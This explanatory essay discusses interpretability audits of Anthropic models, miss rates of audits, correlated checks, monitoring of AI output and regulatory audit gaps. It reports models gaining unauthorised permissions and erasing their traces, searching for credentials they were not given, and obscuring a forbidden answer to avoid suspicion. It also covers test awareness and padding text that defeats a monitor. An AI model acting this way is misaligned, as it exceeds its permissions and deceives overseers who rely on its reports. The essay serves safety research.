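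In one flagged transcript, a latent for strategic manipulation fired while the model searched the file system for the scoring criteria. The researchers also examined coding sessions from the company's internal use of early versions. In one, the model planted code in a configuration file to gain permissions it wasn't supposed to have, and wrote the code to erase itself afterwards. Latents for manipulation and concealment fired as it did so. The company has not seen such cover-ups in the final version.

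These are claims of presence, so gaps in the dictionary don't undermine them, and anyone with the transcripts can check them.

In another session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, but it wrote too broad a query and saw the answer to its task. It submitted that answer and widened the confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic reports that no worrying latents were active while the model wrote the query, which suggests that the query was an accident. This inference is reasonable because latents for cheating fired strongly once the answer appeared, so the dictionary had relevant latents and they worked in this context. An inspector who finds no worrying latents active anywhere in a model has no such evidence that the dictionary can detect what they are looking for.

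A latent for wrongdoing can also restrain the model. When an early version searched for credentials it hadn't been given, strengthening its latent for unsafe and risky code made it refuse to continue. Weakening the latent also reduced the search, but the model then did the task by ordinary means. Anthropic suggests that such latents represent both the action and a sense that it is bad. An inactive latent could then mean that the model is doing nothing unsafe, or that it doesn't represent its actions as unsafe.

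The researchers looked for unspoken test awareness mainly by using written descriptions of activations, such as those an NLA produces. In automated audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs of awareness, most of it unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In internal coding sessions, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed any signs. A probe trained to detect test awareness agreed only weakly with the descriptions, so these percentages depend heavily on the tool used.

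### From findings to a risk rating

The inspection has a modest role in Anthropic's separate risk report for Mythos Preview. The report distinguishes coherent misalignment, where a bad goal influences most of what a model does, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some situations. Anthropic considers its audits more informative about coherent misalignment, because more inputs would reveal it. For context-dependent misalignment, which includes any goal with a rare trigger, Anthropic relies more on monitoring and on how the model behaves when staff use it.

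Anthropic takes a similar approach to test awareness. Suppressing the relevant directions made the model somewhat more willing to help with misuse, but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Anthropic concludes that test awareness is unlikely to have undermined its assessment, mainly based on evidence from internal use, where the model isn't being tested. The company acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that suppression would reliably reveal hidden misalignment, so the check's miss rate is unknown.

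The report gives some evidence about the miss rate of the audits as a whole, which combine several methods. In the latest exercise, researchers trained a model to put bugs in code, but only after it had used the same memory file across several sessions, and the audit missed this behavior. Notes to the report list 18 earlier planted cases, and human or automated investigators identified 15 of them. Pooling these very different cases gives 4 misses in 19, or 21%, with an upper bound of about 42% at 95% confidence. That bound is about the same as the miss rate of the best tool in *AuditBench*. Only one of the major exercises involved extensive work to make the planted trait hard to discover.

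Later models received similar ratings. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, quotes Anthropic as rating overall alignment risk very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. In a card for a successor to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reports that tests and real use seem largely distinguishable in the model's internal representations, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. The effects may differ between models. According to the technology site AllThings.How, suppressing test awareness in Claude Opus 4.7 increased deceptive behaviour more than in earlier models, and Anthropic released the model before fully resolving the finding.

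Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also rates the alignment risk as very low. Its summary bases this rating on the company's earlier judgment that the risk from Claude Fable 5 was very low, and on the absence of new concerning properties in Opus 5. The rating is a claim of low probability, and it inherits any oversight in the inspection of Fable 5. The card puts its analyses of the model's internals in a section on the reliability of the alignment assessment, so they serve as a check on the other evidence.

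In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic refers to increased uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. It attributes this uncertainty to the models' behavior, not to anything found by inspecting the models internally.

### How much to expect from inspection

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a much more ambitious goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He wrote that the company aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the longer run, he hopes for something like a brain scan that would have a high probability of finding tendencies to deceive or seek power, along with many other faults. A developer would scan the model, fix the problem and scan again.

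The best argument for this goal is that behaviour is a poor guide to deception. Amodei compares relying on behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He also points to rapid progress, since researchers had only recently learned to identify millions of concepts and trace some of the steps between them. He would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years. But he estimates that even a small model may have a billion concepts. The 30 million found in Claude 3 Sonnet would be 3% of that.

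Finding most problems is a lower standard than certifying that there are none. If a model had a 5% chance of containing hidden content, a clean result from an inspection that catches 51% of such content would lower that chance only to about 2.5%. Amodei presumably means something much better than that by "reliably", and a scan that found 95% of problems would be extremely valuable. But it still couldn't certify that a model has no hidden content, unless missing the other 5% were acceptable for the decision being made.

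Neel Nanda, who co-wrote DeepMind's negative results on SAEs, once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In May 2025 he argued, in a personal capacity, that neither inspection nor behavioural testing is likely to provide them for AI systems far more capable than people. He tentatively defined "highly reliable" as a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Superposition and reconstruction error make it very hard to show that a model has no deceptive circuit, because the inspector may have missed one. He allowed that a breakthrough could change this, perhaps with AI systems doing the research and reading every latent in detail.

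Nanda still sees interpretability as one layer of protection among several, useful even with a high miss rate if it catches things that the other layers don't. He objects to demanding near-certainty from behavioural tests while overlooking similar weaknesses in inspection.

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out a "pragmatic vision" for the field, in which researchers drop full reverse-engineering as the main aim and judge methods by their progress on specific problems. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes this as part of a wider shift at the largest AI companies, with Anthropic as the exception. The change makes sense for a team that wants useful tools soon. It means no longer pursuing the complete list of features that a certificate would need, but it doesn't show that such a list is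 impossible.

In a 2023 essay, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went further, questioning whether interpretability is the right tool for finding deception at all and arguing that preventing deception looked more workable. He considered searching for dangerous features a mistake because a feature isn't good or bad in itself. He also noted that a system can do part of its thinking outside the network. The planted model that Anthropic's audit missed is a partial example, since its behaviour depended on a file it had written to in earlier sessions. Segerie's argument works well against searching a list of labels, but less well against the Mythos Preview analyses, where researchers watched latents during particular actions and checked what the model did.

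A developer might also settle for evidence of a trend. If latents for deception become less active from one version to the next, deception may be declining even though the dictionary is incomplete. For example, latents for harmful AI personas and for jailbreaks about misaligned AIs became less active in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic took as a sign of real improvement.

Comparing two versions of a model requires much less than a complete list of features, but the latents in the dictionary have to be representative of the missing features. Suppose the known latents for deception have a total activity of 30 units in the old version and the missing features have 10. If the known latents fall to 15 in the new version while the missing features rise to 30, the developer sees a 50% fall even though the total has risen from 40 to 45. A developer could cause this by adjusting the training until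 the known latents showed little activity. Anthropic avoids training directly against its monitoring of activations, although the findings do influence its training decisions. Some latents also have a restraining effect, so a fall in activity could mean less wrongdoing or less reluctance to do wrong.

### How low the miss rate has to be

Some of this disagreement is really about how much certainty a decision needs. Suppose releasing a model brings a benefit *B* if all goes well, and hidden content would cause a harm *H*. A developer who weighs the two by their probabilities should release the model only if, roughly,

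$$P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{clean}) \times H < B$$

If *H* is 100 times *B*, the remaining probability must be below 1%. Starting from 5%, that requires a miss rate below about 19%, which a good but imperfect scan could achieve. If *H* is 10,000 times *B*, the miss rate must be below about 0.19%. To demonstrate that, a developer would have to plant more than 1,500 cases and find every one. Meeting Amodei's goal could therefore be enough for the first decision, but Nanda's doubts apply to the second.

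### When two checks miss the same thing

Several weak checks could together reach a low miss rate, but only if they miss different things. Suppose an inspection of latents and a behavioural audit each miss 25% of hidden content. If their misses are independent, both miss it in 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of cases. If they always miss the same cases, the second check adds nothing and the combined miss rate is still 25%. In general, if each check has a miss rate of *m* and ρ is the correlation between their misses,

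$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\,m(1 - m)$$

| Correlation | Both checks miss | Left of a 5% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 15.6% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 25% | 1.3% |

The planted model with the memory file is some evidence for combining checks. The audit missed it, but Anthropic found that its monitoring of model use would detect the harmful behaviour and that its monitoring of training would detect the data used to plant it. This is only one case, and nobody had trained the model to hide the behaviour in other contexts.

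An inspection of latents and a behavioural test may also miss the same things, because they often use the same transcripts. If none of those transcripts contains the trigger, both will come back clean, however different the tools are. The checks are then most correlated on the hidden content that is hardest to find. A method that examined the weights directly might avoid this problem, but such methods don't yet work on models of this size.

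The checks can also rely on the same evaluators. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical reading of that document, points out that most of the evaluators come from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Models from this family also label latents, sort transcripts and grade audits. In the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic considers whether these models might cooperate to hide misalignment and judges it unlikely. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, many chosen without the models' scores, and noticed few important problems that the models had missed. This is decent evidence against widespread failures, but the reading would probably not reveal a failure that occurs in a tiny share of transcripts.

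### Whether another method does better

The main alternative to inspection is to have another language model read the model's output, including its written reasoning, and flag anything suspicious. Anthropic tested one such monitor, which it uses when its staff work with its models.

| Suspicious material | Share that the monitor flagged |
|---|---|
| Secret side tasks, with written reasoning | 97% |
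| Secret side tasks that Mythos Preview completed in a second test | 93% |
| A benchmark of hard cases | 87% |
| The same, after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | 63% |
| The same, with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 32% |
| The best strategy from an outside expert | About 0% |

The expert came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system. The monitor's results ranged from nearly perfect to useless, so no single miss rate describes it. The worst result is the relevant one against an opponent who knows the monitor's weaknesses, though Anthropic doubts that Mythos Preview could reliably exploit them.

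Even so, this is much more than anyone knows about the latents used to search training transcripts, which the company presents through individual cases. It is easy to test whether a monitor catches a suspicious transcript, but testing whether a latent fires on a hidden intention is far harder because someone must first give a model a realistic one.

Inspection's one clear advantage is that it can reveal what a model doesn't write down. *Construct validity* raises the concern that monitoring written reasoning misses reasoning that never appears in the text. Anthropic accepts that models leave things out, but argues that they can't do long chains of reasoning without writing down the steps. If that is right, monitoring should work best on complicated plans, and inspection would be most useful for simple dispositions, such as recognising a test and behaving better.

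Comparisons based on planted cases may also understate the value of inspection. A commenter on Nanda's argument pointed out that companies put far more effort into making a commercial model sound friendly than researchers put into a planted one. So although questioning works well on planted models, a production model's outputs might reveal less than its activations. This is plausible, but nobody can confirm it without knowing what hidden content a production model has.

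### What regulators ask for

Seth and Sankarapu argue that laws and other governance frameworks increasingly rely on claims that behavioural tests can't support, such as the absence of hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective throughout a test produces the same record as a model without one. The test misses every such model, so by Bayes' rule a clean result doesn't change the probability that the model has such an objective.

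Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 governance instruments, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53, and compared the access that each seems to require with the access that independent evaluators normally get. The levels of access run from observing a model's behaviour, to reading documents about it, to examining its internals. When an instrument requires more access than evaluators have, they call the difference an audit gap. They think behavioural tests are often enough for narrower claims, such as limits on bias.

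The review is useful but rests partly on judgement, because the instruments rarely specify a verification method. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text and used secondary sources for the rest. The size of the gap also depends on how literally one reads the laws. A regulator may want a developer to take reasonable steps to control a risk, without expecting proof that the risk is absent.

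They don't ask for a complete list of features. They propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer makes a specific claim, for example that a model reliably refuses to help with bioweapons, and supports it with three kinds of evidence from inside the model:

- a linear probe that predicts whether a prompt calls for a refusal, with an AUC of at least 0.95 on new cases
- an experiment showing which components the model needs in order to refuse
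- a comparison showing that this mechanism emerged during safety training

An independent evaluator would repeat the work in a secure computing environment, within a fixed budget, and publish the result even if the attempt failed. Seth and Sankarapu think this is feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet in full for the largest ones.

The pilot would be a real improvement on asking the public to trust a developer's own summary. But it tests claims that a model does something in a stated context, while the argument for the pilot starts from claims that a model has no hidden objective. The required AUC also allows misses. A probe that never raised a false alarm but gave no signal on 10% of the relevant prompts would still have an AUC of 0.95. Seth and Sankarapu hope that agreement between the three kinds of evidence will compensate for the weaknesses of each, but that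 again depends on whether they fail independently. All three concern the same model and behaviour, and a developer could train a model to pass them.

Developers could instead argue that a deployment would be safe even if the model were misaligned, because of limits on what it can do and checks on its work. This argument requires no claim about what the model contains. Seth and Sankarapu see it as a complement, since they read some laws as requiring claims about the model itself. If their pilot can't produce reproducible evidence from inside models, they think regulators should ask developers to prove narrower claims.
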